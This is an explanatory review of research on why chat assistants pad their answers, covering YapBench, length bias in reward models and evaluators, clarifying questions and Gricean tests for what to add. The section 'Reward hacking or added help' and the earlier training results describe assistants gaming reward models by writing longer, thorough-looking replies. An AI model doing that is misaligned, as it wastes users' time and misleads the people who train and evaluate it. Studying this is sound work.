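Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, measured the second ability in 76 models. Their test, YapBench, has 304 prompts that need only a very short reply. Some are factual questions, such as "What is the capital of Australia?", some ask for a single line of computer code, and some are too vague to answer, such as "help". For each prompt, the researchers wrote a reference answer, the shortest reply that is still correct and clear. A model's score is how many characters longer its reply is than the reference answer. If the reference answer is "Canberra", for example, "The capital of Australia is Canberra." scores 29.

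The typical excess differed at least tenfold between models. Models tended to surround single lines of code with explanation and to answer vague messages with long guesses instead of a clarifying question. A vague message gives the assistant almost no information about the user's purpose, so its reply is especially likely to be mostly padding.

YapBench counts every additional character as excess, which is reasonable for its own prompts because the researchers chose ones where there is little worth adding. But in the hotel bar, the same rule would score "No, but we have iced coffee" as worse than "No". An assistant could get a perfect score without volunteering anything useful. ProactBench has the opposite weakness, because its listed grounds for failing a reply don't include saying too much. An assistant might pass by giving the tip about packing the car along with nine useless ones. The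 iced tea and blanket scenes avoid both problems because they distinguish an answer that names only the competitor from both a bare "no" and a full list, so they are worth running on current models.

Shortening a model's output without regard to what the listener needs can also make it ambiguous. In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026), models learned to describe objects in pictures from estimates of where a listener would look. One version cut the average description from 15.4 words to 4.0, and the descriptions became less redundant but more ambiguous.

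VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *Flout at Your Own Risk*, treat padding and omission as two ways of breaking the maxim of quantity. They study language models that direct the building of a block structure, where each director sees only one side of the finished design. Their theory predicts that both faults tend to produce a move that is allowed but wrong, which is harder to notice than one that fails outright. The directors give instructions rather than answers, but an omission could be just as hard to notice in an answer, as when a customer hears only "no" and can't tell that there was iced coffee.

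## Why preference training lengthens answers and how readers respond

Preference training may be part of the reason some language models list every option where most people would name one. Raters and reward models can have a length bias, a tendency to favour longer replies whatever they contain. Even a slight bias can make a model's answers much longer.

### From a slight preference to a long answer

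The process has four steps:

1. Raters see two replies to the same message and choose one. Suppose they choose the longer one 56% of the time.
2. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices. It gives each reply a score R, and it puts the probability that raters prefer reply A to reply B at exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)). If it had learned nothing except the effect of length, it would score the longer reply about 0.24 higher, because that gap gives 56%.
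3. The assistant writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kind more likely.
4. Developers repeat the third step many times.

The raters in this example still choose the shorter reply 44% of the time. But the longer reply always scores higher, so the assistant can keep raising its score by writing more. Adding a sentence is also easier than working out which sentence the user needs.

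*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured these steps in a small Llama model from Meta, using three sets of preferences. In WebGPT, people compared answers to open-ended questions. In Stack, the preferences came from upvotes on a technical question-and-answer site. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies in each pair, following prompts that made one worse. The table gives lengths in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

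| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the longer reply won | 56% | 60% | 63% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The preference for longer replies was mild, but the reward models' scores followed length closely. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently each reward model ranked each pair of replies during training. Confidence stayed low for most pairs. The longer reply was preferred in most of the pairs that a model ranked correctly with high confidence, while its most confident mistakes were mostly on pairs where the shorter reply was preferred. Length seems to have been easier to learn than other reasons for preferring a reply.

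For the last row, the researchers compared replies of similar length from before and after training. The 2% for WebGPT is less certain than it looks, because few replies after training were as short as those before it. The figure was 15% when they kept replies shorter by penalising the model more heavily for departing from its starting point.

### Training on length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored content:

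reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

With a target of 156 tokens, the length reward gives a 78-token reply a score of 0.5 and a 156-token reply a score of 1, even if the reply is nonsense. Language models imitating human raters then compared the trained models' replies with the starting model's. On WebGPT, the model trained with the ordinary reward won 58% of the time and the model trained on length won 56%. On RLCD, the figures were 63% and 64%.

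Another result suggests that length alone does not explain the simulated raters' preferences. On WebGPT, the longest of eight replies from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while replies from the model trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for departing from the starting model discouraged repetition, so the model had to reach its target length with more descriptive text. Some of the extra words may therefore have been useful, even though training did not reward usefulness. The experiment is stronger evidence that the reward models were poor than that long answers are poor.

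### Newer training and attempts at correction

More recent models can lengthen their answers just as much. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that a standard form of reinforcement learning doubled the average response of Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343 on one benchmark. With the paper's correction, the average was 1,178 tokens, and the benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8, a gain at least comparable to that from standard training. The extra tokens therefore did little for the score. They may include reasoning that the model writes before its answer, which a user might never read.

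The simplest correction subtracts a penalty proportional to the reply's length, regardless of content. *CoLD* (2025) lists several alternatives, including one that separates the rewards for length and quality, then recombines them according to the query. That seems closer to what a user needs, since "explain inflation" needs a longer answer than a question about a drink.

Corrections have had mixed results. Singhal and colleagues balanced the preference data so that longer replies won no more often than shorter ones. On Stack, this cut the average reply to 148 tokens, and simulated raters preferred the replies to those from standard training 57% of the time. On RLCD, the reward model still favoured length almost as strongly as before. On WebGPT, the reward model trained on balanced data predicted raters' choices little better than guessing. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference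 Feature Preservation* (2025) found that two common corrections, one of them a length penalty, shortened replies only to a limited extent when training ran for several rounds.

Some developers therefore watch for length bias during training. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that the company's reward models favoured longer outputs over concise ones that may have been better. Fixes made before reinforcement learning often failed once it began, so MiniMax monitors length throughout training and recalibrates the reward model when the bias appears.

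Reward models can still score longer replies higher even after their developers have tried to remove length bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports correlations between length and reward of 0.27 to 0.37 in three such cases. A further correction raised the highest correlation to 0.44 and didn't significantly change the other two. These figures don't prove that bias remains, because longer replies may sometimes be better. They also can't be compared directly with the 2023 figures, which Singhal and colleagues calculated separately for each message. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) discusses how correcting one bias redirects the pressure of training elsewhere. A model that can no longer gain by writing more might gain by sounding more certain.

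Length bias is evidently still a problem, though developers can sometimes control it. Outsiders cannot easily establish how much it lengthens the answers of the leading commercial assistants, because repeating these measurements would require the companies' reward models.

### Comparing answers at equal length

Length bias also distorts the tests that researchers use to compare assistants. In AlpacaEval, a version of GPT-4 judges each assistant's replies to 805 instructions against baseline replies. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers with those it gave when told to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The concise answers won 22.9% of the time and the detailed ones 64.3%.

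Their solution is to estimate how an assistant would do if its replies were as long as the baseline's. They model the probability of winning as:

P(win) = logistic(model + φ × tanh(d) + instruction)

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a probability. The "model" term represents the assistant's general quality relative to the baseline, and the "instruction" term accounts for some instructions suiting one of the two better. The difference in length, in standard deviations, is d, and φ is how much length affects the judge. The tanh function makes each further increase in length matter less.

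Suppose an assistant is as good as the baseline, so the first and last terms are zero, but its replies are one standard deviation longer. If φ is 0.8, the length term is 0.8 × tanh(1) ≈ 0.61, and the assistant wins about 65% of the time. Setting d to zero removes the length term and gives the length-controlled win rate of 50%.

With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rates ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The test's ranking of assistants also moved closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the replies of two anonymous models, with the rank correlation rising from 0.94 to 0.98. This is good evidence that the uncorrected test overrated longer answers.

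But the same calculation can remove credit that an assistant deserves. Suppose the assistant says "No, but we have iced coffee" where the baseline just says "No", and the judge prefers its reply because it mentions the coffee. The assistant's useful replies are also its longer ones, and the formula has no term for whether the extra words were worth reading, so the regression can attribute its wins to length. Its win rate would then fall from 65% to 50%, just like that of an assistant that had added only padding.

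The estimate can also fail if an assistant's replies are nearly always longer than the baseline's. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that separating the effect of length from that of the model requires both long and short replies from each model. It suggests prompting models for both when they don't produce them on their own.

One study suggests that removing the effect of length could remove a good deal of content. Hu and colleagues (2024), cited by Borisov and colleagues, divided a reply's chance of winning into a part that depends on length, because length affects the amount of information, and a part that doesn't. They argued that longer replies win mainly because they contain more information. But more information doesn't necessarily make a reply more helpful, as in the Chardonnay example.

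### How much excess assistants produce

YapBench, a test by Borisov and colleagues, avoids part of this difficulty by using prompts that need only a very short reply. The table shows how many characters longer than the reference answer the typical reply was for three of the 76 models.

| Model | Vague messages | Factual questions | One-line code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 23 |
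| Grok 4 Fast | 56 | 154 | 2 | 70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 50 | 21 | 87 |

All three were among the ten least wordy models, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, was the least wordy. When someone asked for the largest planet, it answered "Jupiter", while three newer models added facts such as the planet's diameter. But newer models weren't reliably wordier. Among 57 models with known release dates, the correlation between date and excess was only 0.21, so the date accounts for about 4% of the variation. A single figure for a model's wordiness can also mislead, because wordiness can vary with the kind of question. Grok 4 Fast, for example, almost never added anything to a line of code but added a sentence or two to a simple fact.

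In one answer, 87 characters is about a sentence, which takes a few seconds to read. That length matters more over many questions, or when the sentence makes the answer harder to find. The averages also come from each model's typical replies, so they leave out occasional very long ones.

These results describe models available by the end of 2025, not the leading models of late 2026. Borisov and colleagues also tested them without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company usually gives its assistant, so the same model may be more or less wordy in an app.

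YapBench doesn't show why the models wrote too much. Preference training and uncertainty are both possible causes. Borisov and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and colleagues (2025) in which models often gave wordy answers even when told to be concise. GPT-4 did so about half the time on some tasks. The wordy answers tended to be less accurate and were more common when the model was less certain. A person who doesn't know an answer may also talk at length without giving one.

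### What readers prefer and believe

The raters whose choices shape an assistant read answers to compare them, while users have to put them to use. Borisov and colleagues cite two studies that favour brevity. Juneja and colleagues (2024) found that people preferred simple explanations for simple matters and more complex ones only when the subject required it. Chou and Hsu (2021) found that people whose conversations with a chatbot took less mental effort had more positive attitudes towards it and were more inclined to keep using it. The second result is only an association, since the chatbot may also have solved the problem in the easier conversations.

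People can also place too much confidence in longer answers. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people a language model's answers with explanations and asked how likely the answers were to be right. People tended to overestimate the model's accuracy, and longer explanations raised their confidence even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. People judged the model's accuracy better when the researchers changed the explanations to express the model's own level of confidence.

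This is more serious than a few wasted seconds, because someone may act on a wrong answer that she would otherwise have checked. It may also help explain length bias in raters, because a rater who doesn't know the answer to a medical question can't easily judge which reply is correct but can see which looks more thorough. If the dilution effect applies to answers, a longer answer could make a user trust the assistant more while giving less weight to the fact she needs.

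A user's preference and confidence are only indirect evidence that an answer is useful. A user may prefer the longer of two answers about a mortgage, feel more confident after reading it, and still choose the wrong mortgage.

### Telling raters what the request is for

Raters usually see a request without knowing why the user made it. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, in *Contextualized Evaluations* (2025), tested whether having more context would change raters' preferences. They took 1,881 requests that lacked important context, such as "Is coffee good for you?", and for each one used language models to generate as many as ten follow-up questions with possible answers. For the coffee question, the context might include the user's high blood pressure or how long or detailed an answer she wanted.

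The researchers compared three pairs of models under three conditions: neither the models nor the raters saw the context, only the raters saw it, or both did. Three people judged each pair of replies to 100 of the requests, and language models judged replies to the full set. The table shows how often GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash won, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

| Who saw the context | GPT-4o, human raters | Gemini, human raters | GPT-4o, model raters | Gemini, model raters |
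|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% | 49% | 39% | 53% |
| Raters only | 41% | 51% | 54% | 46% |
| Raters and models | 53% | 33% | 68% | 32% |

The first two rows are the best test of whether context changes raters' preferences, because the conditions differ only in what the raters knew. People's preferences hardly changed, but model raters' preferences reversed. In the other two pairs, people also kept the same favourite, while model raters reversed their preference in one and went from a near tie to a clear preference in the other. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that model raters check more systematically whether a reply meets each stated requirement.

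People's preference for Gemini reversed only when the models had the context too. Knowing a user's purpose therefore helps partly because models write different answers, not just because people judge the same answers differently.

With context, raters also gave reasons based on surface features less often, by 5 to 7 percentage points, and reasons based on content more often. This fits the idea that raters rely on appearances when they don't know what an answer is for. But Malaviya and colleagues counted length and conciseness as surface features and level of detail as content, so "it's longer" and "it's more detailed" would be counted differently even if both raters liked the same paragraph. The result therefore doesn't show that context reduces the preference for longer answers.

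Stating the desired length didn't fully solve the problem either. When the researchers told GPT-4o how long or detailed an answer should be, it met some of these requests much better than others, and its answers were often too simple or too wordy. Another language model scored the answers. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer assistants may do better.

### What developers ask for

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its assistants should behave, OpenAI (2025) gives reasons for both long and short answers. It wants responses to be thorough and educational, and prefers a complete email or working program to a fragment that the user must finish. It also tells the assistant to avoid redundant text, which wastes users' time and developers' money, and not to repeat what it has already told the user or add excessive disclaimers.

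In OpenAI's examples, how much an answer should include depends on the question. When a user asks for the capital of France, the approved answer is "Paris is the capital of France," and adding a paragraph about the country's culture breaks the guideline. When a user asks how many piano tuners there are in Chicago, a bare estimate also breaks it, because she needs to see the assumptions behind the number. YapBench would count even the approved answer about Paris as too long.

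Some of the guidance covers additions that users haven't requested. If a user asks for a small change to her code, and the code seems to contain an unrelated bug, the assistant should mention the bug when it is in a conversation. When another program will read the output, it should return only the code. For spoken answers, OpenAI recommends giving a short overview when there are many possible suggestions, then offering more detail.

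OpenAI doesn't give the assistant a formula for weighing these reasons. It wants longer answers for complicated topics and shorter ones for simple factual questions or casual conversation, so the assistant still has to judge what the user needs. None of the main changes that OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list for an August 2026 update to the Model Spec is about length.

Anthropic takes a similar approach in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. It wants Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally and to consider the goals behind them. Claude should volunteer relevant information by default unless it isn't useful enough to include, and Anthropic considers needless caveats a fault. This would favour mentioning the iced coffee but not warning about caffeine, unless the customer had a reason to avoid it.

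These documents show only how the companies want their assistants to behave. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against the published guidelines of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using 2,360 prompts, and found consistent gaps between the guidelines and the models' behaviour. That result covers the guidelines as a whole, so we can't infer from it how well the models followed the advice on length.

### Reward hacking or added help

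When preference training makes answers longer, the cause may be reward hacking, in which the assistant has learned that looking thorough earns a higher score. Or the longer answers may contain more of what people need, in which case the training has worked. Singhal and colleagues accept that rewarding length can be legitimate when the extra length makes an answer more informative.

A preference for longer answers that are plainly worse would support the first interpretation. Borisov and colleagues describe a study by Chiang and Lee (2024) that used questions that needed no calculation because the answers were already in the text. Models trained on human preferences often calculated anyway and sometimes introduced mistakes. GPT-4, as the judge, tended to prefer the longer answer even when it was wrong and the shorter one was right. Added help can't explain that preference, although a human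 judge might have noticed the mistake.

It would also help to know which answers get longer. If training lengthened explanations of inflation but left the answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" at one word, this would suggest the assistant was responding to users' needs. If both answers grew equally, this would suggest a general habit of writing more. YapBench found plenty of excess text in answers to simple questions, but researchers would need to test the same model before and after preference training to tell which explanation is right.

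Another test is to keep responses from getting longer during training and see what is lost. Qwen3-8B improved about as much without longer responses, which favours the reward-hacking explanation. Several of the corrections that Singhal and colleagues tried made replies less popular with the simulated raters. This result is harder to interpret, because the shorter replies may have lost useful content or only the appearance of thoroughness.

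Users' decisions would provide the most direct evidence of whether longer answers help them. Researchers could give people short or long answers before they choose a mortgage or a medicine, then compare the choices. Longer answers would count as helpful only if they led to better choices, not just greater confidence in equally good ones.

Both interpretations can also be true of the same answer. Suppose raters know that a customer wants a cold drink without alcohol, and compare "No" with "No, we have iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay". They could reasonably prefer the list because it mentions the coffee, even if they had no bias towards length. But their choice rewards the whole reply, including the Chardonnay, so training could teach the assistant to list everything on the menu. Comparing the full list with "No, but we have iced coffee" would be more informative, because the shorter reply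 already contains the most useful addition. If raters still chose the list, length bias would be a more likely explanation.

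## Whether human answering is a sound model for a chat assistant

If raters reward the full drinks list, an assistant will learn to answer differently from a good bartender. This is a fault only if the bartender is the right model for an assistant. The argument that he is goes like this:

1. People's additions are cooperative because they serve a purpose that the answerer has inferred.
2. An assistant can infer the questioner's purpose too.
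3. Extra detail costs about as much in a chat as in a conversation between people.
4. Users expect about the same of an assistant as they do of a person.
5. An assistant should therefore add what a cooperative person would add.

Each of the four premises is partly true, but the exceptions affect what an assistant should add.

### People as a standard

The bar and blanket experiments support the claim about purposes, since most of the alternatives people offered suited the questioner. But people also add details that nobody needs, such as the full drinks list or that a restaurant takes cash. An assistant that copied people's typical behaviour would add such details too.

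A defender can reply that an assistant should copy how people choose additions, not every addition they make. This is a better argument, but it depends on well-chosen additions being helpful. The experiments recorded only what answerers wrote, not whether the customer welcomed the offer of iced coffee. The missing evidence hardly matters for such a short offer, because a customer who dislikes coffee loses only a second or two, but it matters more for a paragraph.

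The evidence also comes mostly from refusals, and restaurateurs who accepted the card Clark's caller asked about rarely added anything. Human answering therefore gives an assistant good reason to suggest an alternative after "no", but much less reason to add anything after "yes".

### How little an assistant may know

A bartender can see his customer, knows what people usually want from a bar, and can watch her reaction when he suggests coffee, whereas a chat assistant may have only one line of text. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,000 real messages to a commercial assistant and found that over half lacked critical information. For example, "Recommend a laptop" doesn't include a budget or intended use.

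An assistant can sometimes infer why a user is asking from earlier messages or from its memory of past conversations. If a user spent yesterday comparing mortgages, her request today to "explain inflation" is probably about her mortgage. But she may instead be helping her daughter with homework, which the assistant wouldn't know unless she mentioned it.

Extra context can also hide an ambiguity without resolving it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models answered more accurately when given retrieved text along with a question, but became less likely to ask for clarification, whether or not the question was ambiguous.

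### Asking instead of guessing

An assistant that doesn't know the user's purpose could ask, but language models seldom do so by default. Zhang and colleagues took 250 complete requests and made two vaguer versions of each. For example, they removed the word "summarise" from a request to summarise an article in five bullet points about economics, then removed the details too, which left only "Help me work on this article". They tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and none replied with a question to more than 11% of the requests in either vaguer set.

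The models may well detect the ambiguity. According to *Knowing but Not Showing*, the same model can show quite different levels of awareness of an ambiguity depending on whether the prompt tells it to answer the question or analyse it.

Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies on a model called Qwen3.5-27B. The table shows how often it asked a question.

| Version of the model | Task unclear | Task unclear and details missing | Nothing missing |
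|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| With a prompt encouraging questions | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| After training that rewarded useful questions | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

The prompt made the model ask more questions about all requests, including those that needed none. With training, it learned to recognize which requests needed questions. Its answers to the vaguest requests also matched what the user wanted more closely, scoring 0.67 out of 1, up from 0.38.

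However, another language model played the user and cooperated whenever a question was relevant. Real users may be impatient or may not know the answer. The scoring also counted a question as the right response to every vague request. The results therefore show that a model can be trained to detect missing information, but they don't show that asking for it is always worth interrupting the user.

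*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people seldom asked a question when an instruction was ambiguous. When they did ask, they had usually acted already and wanted to check that they had done the right thing.

Guessing first can be sensible. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a user types "explain inflation", and the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that she is a pupil and a 30% chance that she is choosing a mortgage. The right explanation is worth 10 to her and the wrong one is worth 4. If the assistant writes for the pupil, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. If it asks first, the value is 10 minus the value she loses by having to read and answer the question. The assistant should ask only if that loss is below 1.8.

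This changes if she can correct a wrong guess. Let c be the effort of answering the assistant's question, and k the effort of reading the wrong explanation and saying what she meant. Asking is worth 10 − c, because she always has to answer the question. Guessing first is worth 10 − 0.3k, because she has to correct the assistant only 30% of the time. Guessing is better unless a correction takes more than about three times as much effort as a question.

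Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built a program that makes this kind of comparison. It generates several guesses at what the user means and estimates how much her reply to a question would improve its answer. It then subtracts the effort of reading the question and writing the reply, and asks the question only if the result is better than acting at once.

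On simulated cooking tasks, the program satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's unstated preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as the program. On ambiguous factual questions, the program relied more on corrections when the user could give them. These users were simulated too, so the results are weak evidence of how much a question annoys a person.

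The calculation also depends on the user noticing a wrong guess and being able to undo its effects. A pupil who gets a paragraph about mortgages will notice at once, but a patient who gets the dose for a different condition may not.

A clarifying question is worthwhile only if the assistant can use the reply. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) lists four conditions: a direct answer would have been wrong, the question is relevant and the user can answer it, the model needs the reply to answer correctly, and the reply is enough for it to do so. An assistant with no information about current mortgage rates gains little by asking whether the user wants a fixed or variable rate.

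Under OpenAI's guidance, which *SpecEval* reproduces, the assistant should usually attempt the request and say what further information would help, unless a wrong assumption would do too much harm or the request is too unclear. One of its examples of a harmful mistake is sending an ex a text meant for the user's spouse. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether assistants leave users in control, instead generally treats a clarifying question as better than guessing or offering a range of information to sort through. Asking first seems right when the assistant might otherwise make a decision that belongs to the user, but excessive for "explain inflation", where a wrong guess wastes half a minute.

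### Who pays for a longer answer

Effort helps keep people's answers short, but an assistant can write a page with almost none. The obvious remedy is to count the reader's time instead. For factual questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues apply no penalty to their program's first 100 words. Beyond that, the penalty rises steadily and reaches 1, the value of a perfect answer, at 200 words. The researchers chose this limit rather than measuring it, and the right one surely varies, since someone standing in a pharmacy has less time to read than someone planning a holiday.

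Some direct evidence suggests that saying less can help. In an experiment reported in *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026), 114 people watched a screen of changing numbers from four simulated drones and clicked on any that became critical. A briefing told them about some of the problems to come, and a voice assistant gave warnings as problems arose. One version of the assistant announced each problem in full, such as "drone 3, battery low". The other left out what the briefing should have made obvious, saying just "battery low", and used the time saved to warn about other problems.

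People with the second assistant detected 7.3 percentage points more of the problems. The advantage was largest when the briefing had covered few of them (86.0% against 74.5%). This assistant also selected which problems to mention and when, so its shorter wording may not account for the whole advantage. It had accurate information about what each person had been told, because the researchers had written the briefings. A chat assistant rarely has this much information about its user.

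A reader can skim a written answer, so a long chat reply may be less of a burden than the same words spoken by a bartender, provided that the answer comes first and the reader can tell what to skip. A customer who doesn't want wine can easily ignore the Chardonnay, but a patient who reads six warnings about a medicine may not know which one applies to her.

Chat users can also get a missing detail in a few seconds by asking a follow-up question, whereas a diner who hadn't heard which cards a restaurant took might have made a wasted trip. This favours shorter answers, but only when the user realises there is more to ask.

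Each added claim may also be false. If an assistant gets 98% of its claims right and its errors are independent, there is an 18% chance of at least one error in ten claims (1 − 0.98¹⁰). People add false claims too. To illustrate a helpful answer to "Is there water on Mars?", Qi and colleagues followed "yes" with the claim that the water exists only as polar ice caps. This addition made the answer partly false, because Mars also has ice underground, far from its poles, and a little water vapour in its air.

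### What people expect of a machine

The philosophical case for applying Grice's maxims to assistants is fairly strong. *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that assistants should follow them, but that what satisfies them varies with context. Miehling, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models in Dialogue*, admit that a person and an assistant aren't equal partners, but still think that holding both to the same maxims makes conversation more predictable and natural.

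Whether users hold machines to Grice's maxims is a separate question. In *Human-AI Interactions Through A Gricean Lens* (2021), Panfili, Duman and colleagues, who worked for Amazon, watched 23 people use Alexa, the company's voice assistant, and asked them to rate its replies from 1 to 5. The researchers then identified replies that might have broken a maxim.

Replies with too much or too little information had an average rating of 4.15, while irrelevant ones averaged 2.86. People complained when Alexa said too little. One user who asked about different kinds of bananas gave the reply a 2 because Alexa named only red ones, and said she had wanted three or four. But another user gave a 5 when Alexa read out the opening paragraph of Wikipedia's article on astronomy. Nobody objected when Alexa gave the distance from Seattle to a Paris restaurant as 4,997.6 miles.

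The study's setting made long answers unusually easy to tolerate, so this result may be weaker evidence against short answers than it seems. Participants followed prompts in a laboratory and received a $100 gift card, so most had no real use for the information and little reason to hurry. The study also took place in 2019, when voice assistants often failed to answer at all. People who have to read long replies all day at work may be less tolerant of them.

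Some users also disliked uninvited additions. After a weather forecast, Alexa suggested asking about its "top skills", and the user said she didn't always love the extra tips. Panfili and colleagues propose a further maxim for conversations with machines, Priority, under which the human decides when to start a new topic. An assistant may have less freedom to change the subject than a bartender, who can mention tonight's live music without seeming rude.

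People may also read less into what a machine leaves unsaid. Das and colleagues describe a study in which people interpreted an ambiguous message more literally when they believed it came from ChatGPT instead of a person, although they rated ChatGPT's communication skills highly. In a doctoral dissertation, Mayn found that people can interpret the same words literally or as an implicature, depending on how competent and cooperative they think the speaker is.

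In other settings, people do work out what a machine means. When Das and colleagues' assistant left out part of a warning, 92.7% of people's first clicks were on a problem the assistant meant, compared with the 29.0% expected from someone relying only on the literal words. The researchers had told participants that they and the assistant had received the same briefing, which probably encouraged them to fill in the gaps. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) found that participants more often preferred replies that responded to an implied meaning.

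An assistant has a reason to be explicit whether or not users read as much into its answers as they would into a person's. A user who reads nothing into a bare "no" hasn't learned whether there is a substitute, and one who reads it as she would a person's answer may wrongly conclude that there isn't one. One Alexa user asked several times who had hit the most home runs for the Seattle Mariners. When Alexa kept failing to answer, she began to think the statistic might not exist.

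Machines also have limitations that people don't expect, so an assistant sometimes needs to say things that a person wouldn't. Miehling and colleagues add a maxim of transparency, which requires the assistant to make clear what it doesn't know and can't do. For example, it should say if its information about interest rates is a year old, which nobody would expect a bank clerk to mention. But they also note that routine disclaimers can frustrate users who want a straight answer.

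The hardest problem is that an assistant has no single social role. People expect a pharmacist, but not a dictionary, to warn them about side effects, and the same assistant may serve as both within five minutes. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) argues that the speaker's role partly determines the purpose of a conversation, and so what honesty requires in it. When the role is unclear, so is how much the speaker should volunteer, and "do what a cooperative person would do" gives no definite advice unless we specify that person's role.

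### Four tests for an addition

These objections leave the human model useful as a guide to choosing additions, but not to how many there should be. We can derive four tests from it:

1. The action test: would the addition change what the questioner does?
2. The follow-up test: would she know to ask for it?
3. The silence test: would leaving it out mislead her?
4. The purpose test: would the best addition be different if her purpose were different?

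The action test comes from the idea that an answer is valuable if it improves a decision. The follow-up test reflects how easy it is to ask again in a chat. A detail can usually wait if the user would know to ask for it, but this answer may be her only chance to hear one she would never think to ask about.

The silence test extends the old rule that a system should prevent the false conclusions its answers would cause. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues give the example of St Athanasius, who was rowing on a river when his persecutors asked where he was. He replied, "Not far away", and they rowed past him. His answer was true, but he deliberately left out what they needed to know. The researchers also think a speaker can be dishonest by saying too much, if this makes the important information harder to find.

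What a speaker must add also depends on what is at stake for the listener. In another of their examples, Norma has read a weather report and believes that it won't rain. If Bob is deciding whether to take an umbrella on a short walk, she can just tell him it won't rain. If he is planning a hike that would be dangerous in the rain, she should warn him that she could be wrong. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues doubt that honesty applies to a machine unless it is appropriate to treat it as a person. But an assistant's silence can mislead a user whether or not we call it dishonest.

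The purpose test uses the same comparison as the blanket experiment. If the best addition depends on the user's purpose, the assistant should include it only when it has some evidence of that purpose. An addition that is the same for every purpose may be padding or something everyone needs to hear, and the silence test can help tell which.

### Six requests

The table applies the tests to one possible addition for each of six requests.

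| Request | Possible addition | Would it change her action? | Would she know to ask? | Would silence mislead? | Does it depend on her purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is there water on Mars?" | Most of it is ice | No | Probably | Slightly | No |
| "Do you have iced tea?" | There is iced coffee | Yes | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
| "Will two days of antibiotics clear my cold?" | Antibiotics don't work on colds | Yes | No | Yes | No |
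| "Does `sort()` return a sorted list in Python?" | `sorted()` does | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Explain inflation" | How it affects fixed-rate mortgages | Only if she is choosing a mortgage | Perhaps | No | Yes |
| The antibiotics question, with "Answer yes or no only" | Antibiotics don't work on colds | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The question about Mars shows a weakness in the action test. Someone who asks out of curiosity isn't choosing between actions, so nothing the assistant adds can pass the test. But "Yes, mostly as ice" is still better than "yes", because it takes a second to read and may stop her from picturing lakes. Qi and colleagues' example answer also mentions that Mars is one of 23 places in the solar system where people have found water. That detail would suit a curious student with time to talk, but not someone checking a quiz answer. If someone asks for the capital of Australia,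 "Canberra" is enough.

When the bar has no iced tea, offering iced coffee does well on all the tests. The offer depends on the customer's purpose, but her being at a bar is good evidence that she wants a drink.

The antibiotics question is the clearest case for elaborating. "No" is true, but the user would probably conclude that she needs more than two days of tablets. The assistant should say that antibiotics don't work on colds, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria. If her doctor prescribed the tablets, it should also tell her to check with the doctor before stopping, since they may be for something else.

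After that, the silence test begins to conflict with keeping the answer short. An assistant could go on to mention allergies, side effects, resistant bacteria and symptoms that need urgent attention, and leaving out any of these could mislead somebody. But a long list could weaken the most important warning. The assistant should therefore choose warnings by how likely they are to apply and how much harm they would prevent.

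The action and follow-up tests give different results in the Python example. The `sort()` method rearranges the existing list and returns `None`, so a programmer who wants a new list should use `sorted()`. This information passes the action test because it changes what she does, but it fails the follow-up test because she would know to ask for it.

We can settle such cases by comparing the time an addition would save with the time it would waste. Let q be the probability that she needs the addition, f the time it would take her to ask for it, and r the time it takes to read. She saves f if she needs the addition and wastes r if she doesn't, so the assistant should include it when q × f is greater than (1 − q) × r. If asking takes 20 seconds and reading about `sorted()` takes two, the addition is worth including when there is more than a 9% chance that she needs it. If the addition were a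 paragraph that takes 40 seconds to read, the chance would have to be more than 67%.

This calculation doesn't apply to things she wouldn't know to ask about. Suppose she pastes in her program, and the assistant notices that it contains a password and that she is about to publish it. She may assume the assistant would mention anything dangerous after reading the whole program, so it should warn her even though she asked only about sorting.

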